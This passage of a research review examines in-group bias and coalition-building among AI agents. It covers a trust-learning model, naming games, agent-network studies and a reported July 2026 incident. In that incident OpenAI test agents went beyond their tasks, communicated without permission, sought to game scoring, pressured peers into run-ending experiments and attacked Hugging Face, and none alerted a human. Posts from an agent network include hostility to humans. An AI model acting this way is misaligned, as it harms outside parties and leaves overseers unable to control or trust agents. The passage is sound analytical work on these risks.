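Suppose the listener thinks the statement has a 20% chance of being right and the speaker has a 10% chance of being wrong. Then Z = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, so the statement is a surprise. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the statement is right rises to 0.18/0.26 = 69%, and the chance that the speaker is wrong rises to 0.08/0.26 = 31%. The listener moves towards the speaker's opinion and trusts the speaker less. The full model tracks how certain the listener is of each belief and changes the less certain one more.

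Under this rule, a listener trusts a speaker more when they agree and less when they disagree. If the listener thinks the speaker is wrong more often than right, it shifts its view away from whatever the speaker says.

The researchers then gave each agent one of two meaningless labels and made some agents biased. The model calculates a as Φ(h), where h is a score for how far the listener agrees with the statement, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the score to a probability. A biased listener uses

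h + b if the speaker has the same label, and h − b if it does not.

With b = 1, an undecided listener (h = 0) reacts as if it were Φ(1) = 84% sure that a group member is right, but only Φ(−1) = 16% sure that an outsider who says the same thing is right. It therefore comes to trust the member and distrust the outsider.

Caticha and colleagues simulated societies of 100 agents in which every agent heard every other about 500 times. They varied b and the share of biased agents, and found four outcomes:

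- **Polarisation without discrimination.** With little or no bias, the agents still split into two camps that trust their own members and distrust the other camp. Chance differences at the start determine who joins which camp, and the labels play no part.
- **Discrimination with opposed opinions.** When b is positive and most agents are biased, the camps form along the labels. Agents trust their own group, distrust the other and hold opposite opinions to it.
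- **Discrimination without opposed opinions.** When b is larger but fewer agents are biased, trust follows the labels but opinions do not. The unbiased agents maintain camps based on opinion, which cut across the groups.
- **Out-group favouritism.** When b is negative and bias is common, agents distrust their own group and trust the other. No stable camps form. Two members of one group may both learn from the same outsider, which brings their opinions closer together, yet they continue to distrust each other.

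Discrimination without opposed opinions can persist without developing into full division. In one such society, the match between labels and opinions was 0.033 on a scale from −1 to 1, and 0.034 after a run 2,000 times as long. It reached 0.597 in a society where every agent was biased, even though the bias was only half as strong. Testing agents one at a time could therefore show how biased each one is, but not which kind of society they will form together.

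The unbiased societies are the most relevant to the causes of tribalism. Hostile camps form in them because each agent trusts those who agree with it and learns from those it trusts, even without labels, human text or a reward for taking sides. Caticha and colleagues derived this rule as the best way for one student to learn from one unreliable teacher, so the camps are a side effect of sensible learning. But the model cannot explain where favouritism towards a label comes from, because the researchers set the parameter b themselves.

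The researchers ran two tests on GPT-5.6 Luna to find out whether language models learn in a similar way. In the first test, the model read six invented records about which of two canal locks had opened first, and was then given the opinion of an analyst whose past accuracy was known. The researchers measured how many further records it took to reverse the model's answer, with and without the analyst's opinion. The opinion moved the model in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements. In the second test, the model estimated how sound another agent's judgement was before and after that agent agreed or disagreed with the model. The estimate moved in the predicted direction in 86.0% of 712 cases.

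These tests support the learning rule but not the part of the model about groups, since neither test included group labels. They also used one language model answering alone. Caticha and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether populations of language models, or of language models and people, enter any of the four states.

### How group size changes a preference

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied populations of language-model agents, but they measured bias for a word rather than for a group. In each round of their naming game, two randomly selected agents each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the game continues until nearly all agents use the same word.

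Running thousands of models at once would have been too expensive. With two words and five encounters, an agent's memory can be in only 1,365 states, so the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in every state. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations of any size. They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B with 11 pairs of words.

The population's choice often differed from what a single agent with an empty memory would have chosen. Interaction sometimes amplified a slight individual preference and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 59.9% of the time, groups of ten 72.0%, groups of 100 98.1%, and groups of 1,000 every time. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred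 "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay".

Chance explains part of the effect of size. In a small group, the first word that agents happen to match on can spread to everyone within a few rounds, but in a large group these chance matches average out, and the result depends on how the model responds to a history containing both words. A model may favour one word before it has any history, yet switch more readily to the other once it has seen both, which could explain the reversals. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

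The agents had no groups and only had to match words, so none of this is in-group favouritism. But a way of treating outsiders can also be a convention. Flint and colleagues found that in some large populations either word would be stable once everyone used it, so the starting point determined which one the population adopted. If the same is true of sharing, a population could remain fair or biased depending on how its first members behaved. Researchers could test this by replacing the two words with two policies, such as favouring one's own group and dividing equally, and varying the number of agents. Lee's results come from societies of 20 agents and may not hold for societies of 200.

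### "Tribes" whose members never meet

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports that tribes resembling those in William Golding's *Lord of the Flies* emerge among AI agents. The experiment uses the El Farol Bar problem, in which people enjoy a bar only if it is not too crowded. Three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request a resource that can serve one or two of them. An agent scores a point if it requests the resource and there is enough for every agent that requested it, or if it holds back and there is not enough. Otherwise it loses a point.

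With four agents and room for two, small models overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds and large ones in 72.5%, both worse than the 31.25% expected if each agent tossed a coin. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs with large and small models also differed in other ways, which confounds the comparison.

To identify the tribes, the researchers pooled 154 agents from 43 runs and used a clustering program to sort them by measures such as how often they requested the resource. The researchers set the number of clusters at three and named them Aggressive, Conservative and Opportunistic.

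These clusters are sets of agents that behaved alike, not in-groups. Most members of a cluster never took part in the same run. The agents could not communicate and saw only the total number of requests, so they had no way to favour a fellow member. No one told them that they belonged to a tribe.

Much of the similarity came from the prompts. The researchers gave most agents a personality, such as cautious or optimistic. Optimists were told that they expected the bar not to be too crowded, and 73% of them ended up in the cluster that requested the resource most often. Cautious agents were told that they preferred to stay at home when in doubt, and 58% of them ended up in the cluster that requested it least. A population of three optimists overloaded the system in 89% of rounds, compared with 25% for a population of three cautious agents.

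The follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), does put agents in groups, but a program forms the groups. Seven agents ran on very small models such as GPT-2. Each had a number that determined how far it followed or went against its model's forecast of demand for a shared resource. In one version, the program sorted agents with similar numbers into tribes and moved those whose loyalty score fell too low. When the resource could serve only two of the seven agents, overload was about 12 points lower with tribes than without. The tribes typically had three, three and one members, which kept all seven agents from rushing to the resource together. When the resource was plentiful, the tribes made overload slightly worse. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups unaided.

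The practical danger in both experiments is that similar agents make the same choice at the same time. They can do this without any loyalty to each other, and a developer could reduce the danger by adding randomness to their decisions.

### What simulated societies can establish

Personality prompts that largely determine the outcome are a common problem in this field. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) assesses 576 simulations from 350 papers against six requirements, whose initials form the name:

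- **Profile:** agents differ from one another, as people do.
- **Interaction:** agents respond to one another and not to summaries written by the researchers.
- **Memory:** agents retain and update what they have learned.
- **Minimal control:** the instructions do not push agents towards the expected result.
- **Unawareness:** agents cannot tell what the experiment is testing.
- **Realism:** researchers compare the results with data about real people, not only with another theoretical model.

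Only 14 simulations met all six criteria, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one. When six recent models read the instructions from these simulations, they correctly identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. They also judged that about half the instructions steered the agents, but these judgements agreed only moderately with those of human experts.

The researchers repeated five published experiments with these faults corrected. One had found that agents come to believe fake news, but its prompt had told them to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of believers fell from 56% to 33%. Another had found that agents tend to form balanced relationships, in which friends share the same enemies, but its prompt had listed everyone's friends and enemies. When agents had to work out these relationships from conversation, the share of balanced relationships fell from 61% to 34%.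 Agents that had befriended two agents who were each other's enemies usually noticed the conflict but stayed friends with both.

The drop in balance suggests that language models are less inclined to take sides than earlier simulations implied. It does not prove that the original agents were only acting out a theory they recognised, because an agent that has to guess who is friends with whom will make more mistakes, which could also lower balance.

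*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) focuses on whether models recognise the experiment. It criticises an earlier naming-game study by some of the same researchers as Flint's. Barrie and Törnberg showed that study's game description to 14 models and asked whether it reminded them of any theory in social science. Most identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat the same word. Many also predicted that the whole population would converge. The models may therefore have reproduced a result from their training data rather than reached it through interaction. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the naming-game researchers respond that their study also found collective biases and critical-mass effects, which they attribute to interaction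 in the population.

The reply is convincing for the later work on group size, because knowledge of coordination games could explain why agents converge but not which word they converge on. GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", while Phi and Qwen populations settled on "her", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences. Llama agents also reversed their preference in groups of six, which a model seems unlikely to have learned in training.

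Mori and Johnson's study is more exposed to leakage, because its personality prompts steer the agents towards particular choices and some of them mention the bar from the El Farol problem. Leakage cannot affect Caticha's model, which contains no language models, but nobody has compared its populations with data from real societies.

Lee's simulation meets several of the requirements, since the agents had memories, acted on one another and received neutral instructions. However, it does not rule out that the model recognised the setup, because two groups of equal size with meaningless names closely resemble a minimal-group experiment. A model repeating the published result would produce Lee's main finding, including the absence of bias when labels are hidden, because it could not recognise the setup without them.

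Leakage of this kind is a narrow form of imitation in which the model copies descriptions of experiments rather than ordinary human behaviour. A bias that depends on recognising Tajfel's experiment might therefore never appear in a warehouse or an office. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a similar case from 1959, in which the psychologist Martin Orne found an effect only among subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Researchers could check for leakage by presenting Kappa and Tilon as two departments in an ordinary scheduling task, then asking the models what the task was for. If models that did not recognise an experiment still favoured their own department, leakage would not explain the bias.

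## Cooperation among deployed agents

Outside studies of group behaviour, nobody sorts agents into groups, and the agents have no minimal-group experiment to recognise. Any groups they form are therefore good evidence of what happens in practice, although the causes are harder to identify without a control condition. The most detailed record comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing organised themselves without permission and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers have also studied much larger populations of agents on social networks built for them.

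### How the agents organised

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work alone. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking other agents for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became a shared board.

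Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, later investigated. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board by 13 July and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agent that started the board had a limited computing budget. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent gave its notes to the second, which became the main coordinator. In its private reasoning, the second agent planned to coordinate a "broad coalition". It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Nine of 30 randomly chosen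 agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, and more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A team-mate had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. It announced a countdown to replacing the file and went ahead when nobody vetoed the plan. The owner later thanked it. But the rules often failed. One agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Another found that someone had changed its team's work despite a request to hold off, and suspected that whoever did it was "reckless or malign".

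Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the rest. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could end their runs. Recruiters could be insistent. When one agent promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours, another told it that the result would "save hundreds" and asked it to keep its promise. The reluctant agent appears to have gone ahead. Another volunteer announced an experiment and never reported back, and the other agents warned one another not to repeat the experiment.

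Few agents refused to take part, although many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Redwood Research describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another continued the attack but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email a real person for access, and the proposer complied. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

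The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. The copies made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators warn that this may have made the agents' motives look better, and their coordination more impressive, than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, so the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. METR adds that the investigators did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

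### Why they cooperated

A common objective explains much of the cooperation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with these tasks all had the same goal, a general way to get a passing score. One agent's success did not reduce another's, so they did not face the alliance dilemma, in which each ally gains by betraying the other.

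The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most agents had several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how the tasks were scored | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or access that all could use | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
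| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective, or returning help | 21 |

The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, but the gap between the first row and the last is large. The agents were mistaken about the scoring, and OpenAI says the effort did not improve their results. Neither fact counts against a strategic explanation, because an agent trained to pursue a high score will act on what it believes about the scoring.

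The risky experiments are harder to explain in this way, because an agent whose run ended could not use what the others learned. But the sacrifice was usually small, because recruiters chose agents that were nearly out of budget and many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and an experiment will certainly end its run but has a 10% chance of helping 200 others to pass. On average, the others gain 20 passes and the agent loses 0.05 of a pass, so it should volunteer if it values another agent's success at more than 1/400 of its own. The experiments are therefore evidence of some inclination to help peers, but not of a strong one. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew from its own trial because it estimated the risk to its task at more than 10%.

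Many agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators saw little sign of agents taking help without contributing. Training may have produced this inclination. OpenAI trains some of its agents to delegate work and communicate, and believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this training. Its monitoring showed that such communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. If the training rewarded whole teams, agents would also have learned to accept a loss for the team's benefit. OpenAI has the best access to the evidence, but a rise during training does not identify the cause. OpenAI could test its explanation by training a similar model without the multi-agent tasks. The METR and Redwood Research investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

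About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. As in the El Farol experiments, similar agents may simply have made the same choice, which could explain how quickly they joined. The agents did not all need to share a model, since some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined. Comparing how agents answered requests from the two models would show whether they favoured copies of their own.

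Conformity probably also contributed. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. OpenAI says that one cause of the incident was that agents adopted other agents' goals. In one of its examples, an agent stopped because it thought the next step was unauthorised, and another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Chen's agents conformed in a similar way.

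The agents may also have been imitating human fiction, which has many groups like theirs and many characters who sacrifice themselves for one. They called themselves a "collective" or a "swarm", and one asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", a term from video games. Some agents did end their own runs, so any imitation went beyond words. As with peer-preservation, this explanation is hard to refute, but researchers could test it by repeating the recruiters' requests in dry technical language and seeing whether fewer agents volunteered.

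### Whether there was an out-group

These agents clearly formed a coalition, but the evidence that they also showed in-group favouritism is thin.

Hugging Face was the most obvious outsider, and the agents harmed it. But they attacked it because they hoped to find information there, and the main coordinator lost interest when its own line of inquiry produced nothing useful. An agent hostile to Hugging Face would have had a reason to continue. The company also had no task to share and had not asked for help, so the agents' treatment of it can't be fairly compared with their treatment of each other.

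The agents do not seem to have treated humans in general as the out-group either. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents were thinking about how to avoid detection by people. The agents were mainly concerned with the automated scoring. Few considered alerting a human, which is troubling for other reasons, but some of those who did thought that reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it, and neither reason involves loyalty to AI.

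The agents on the board also did not keep others out. They answered newcomers' questions, gave them work and shared what they had found. A better test would be to have a member and an outsider, such as a person or an agent from another company, ask the board for the same help. The agents' generosity would be general helpfulness if they helped both equally, and favouritism if they helped only the member.

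### Like linking with like on Chirper

The agents in the incident had a shared problem to solve, whereas those on Chirper.ai had only one another's posts. Chirper.ai is a social network similar to X on which every user is a language-model agent. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English posts that 32,000 of these agents made between April 2023 and May 2024. Most agents started with a short description of their personality, called a backstory. Each had a memory of its past actions and chose when to post, reply, search or follow.

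Hashemi and Macy represented each agent by the average content of its posts and found that agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own network community as to random outsiders. This was partly because agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent as a random one. Agents also became more alike after they connected, and their similarity rose about sixfold in a year. The same happened among 4,805 agents without backstories.

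Exposure could explain this without any preference for one's own kind. The agents found posts by searching for words and browsing popular topics, so an agent that wrote about cats would mostly have come across others that did. Familiarity had a similar effect on Köster's red and blue agents. Some of the later convergence could also come from the whole population growing more alike. Hashemi and Macy describe their evidence as consistent with social influence, but not as proof of it.

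About 31% of the agents posted something toxic at least once, as judged by an automated scoring tool. To see whether these agents formed a group of their own, Hashemi and Macy used assortativity, which is 0 if agents follow others regardless of type and 1 if they follow only their own type:

| Agents sorted by | Chirper | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| One or more toxic posts | 0.064 | 0.125 and 0.150 |
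| Four or more toxic posts, or none | 0.100 | 0.200 and 0.228 |
| Liberal or conservative posts | 0.13 | 0.58 |

On this measure, the agents separated into camps much less than people do. But they scored higher for political polarisation, at 0.78 compared with 0.33 to 0.42 for people. The researchers had kept only agents with a clear political leaning, which may have raised the score.

Toxic posts were often about humans. Some agents used the hashtag #KillAllHumans and others #SaveHumanity, and agents that wrote about humans tended to be either very favourable or very hostile. A program that saw only an agent's backstory predicted which it would be with a score of 80 out of 100, and adding its neighbours' posts and opinions raised the score only to 83. An agent's hostility to humans may therefore often have been part of the character it was given. The models behind these agents are also several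 generations old.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a more recent network for AI agents, is divided into topic communities like those on Reddit. These make it possible to test whether agents prefer familiar members to outsiders. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, used an archive of about 1.1 million posts and as many comments by 103,408 agents. For each post, they measured how much of its author's earlier activity had been in the same community. An author's participation in a community was

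P = log(1 + contributions) + log(1 + active days)

and its affinity with the community was P divided by the sum of its P values for all communities. For example, an agent with nine contributions over four days in one community and a single contribution in another has P values of 3.91 and 1.39. Its affinity with the first is 3.91/5.30, or 74%.

Posts by relative outsiders attracted more comments than posts by authors with high affinity, the opposite of what we would expect if communities favoured their own members. The outsiders' posts were also longer and often ended with a question. When Xu and colleagues compared each author's posts only with that author's own average, familiarity had no consistent effect. This is the most direct test of in-group favouritism on the platform, and it found none. However, the number of comments is an imperfect measure of welcome because comments can be hostile.

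The communities may mean little to the agents. According to *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), more than a third of Moltbook's agents posted in several communities in the two weeks after its launch, compared with fewer than 1% of users in matched Reddit communities. But *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that agents adopted each community's customs and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts early in a thread made later replies more hostile, but agents usually withdrew from a quarrel rather than escalating it.

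It is unclear how much the agents influence one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that Moltbook agents ignored feedback and did not adapt to the agents they interacted with, whereas connected agents on Chirper became more alike. Both findings could be right, because the platforms run different agents and Hashemi and Macy had a full year of Chirper data.

Humans are a more plausible out-group on Moltbook than other communities are. Xu and colleagues searched for sentences that generalise about humans and had GPT-5.1 classify them. Of the 5,248 that judged humans' competence, morality, friendliness or autonomy, 73% were negative, and most concerned competence. Agents described people as slow, inattentive or unable to check machines' work. Another 5,695 generalisations were mostly neutral descriptions. The search picked out only 1.4% of all posts.

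Xu and colleagues did not systematically compare these remarks with what agents write about other agents, so we cannot tell whether the agents are hostile to humans or merely critical of everyone. The researchers also had to exclude sentences that mentioned only "people", because agents often used the word for one another.

Explicit appeals to a common AI identity come from a few accounts. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) looked for posts that spoke for AI agents as a group and did at least two of the following: claim a shared situation, contrast agents with others, or say what agents were owed or threatened by. They found 78 among 1,362 posts, most of which concerned news about AI. Only 26 of the 227 accounts wrote any, and two wrote 44% of them. These posts most often named AI companies, regulators and humans as outsiders.

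Such claims appeared in 11.9% of posts about legal news and 3.0% of posts unrelated to news events. But one author wrote nearly half of the legal ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in analyses that accounted for differences between authors. The claims did not attract extra comments. The count of 78 is also uncertain, because a second language model confirmed only 19 of the 50 claims it checked. Cha and Kim could not verify that every account belonged to an AI agent, so people may have written some of the posts that use "we" to mean AI agents.
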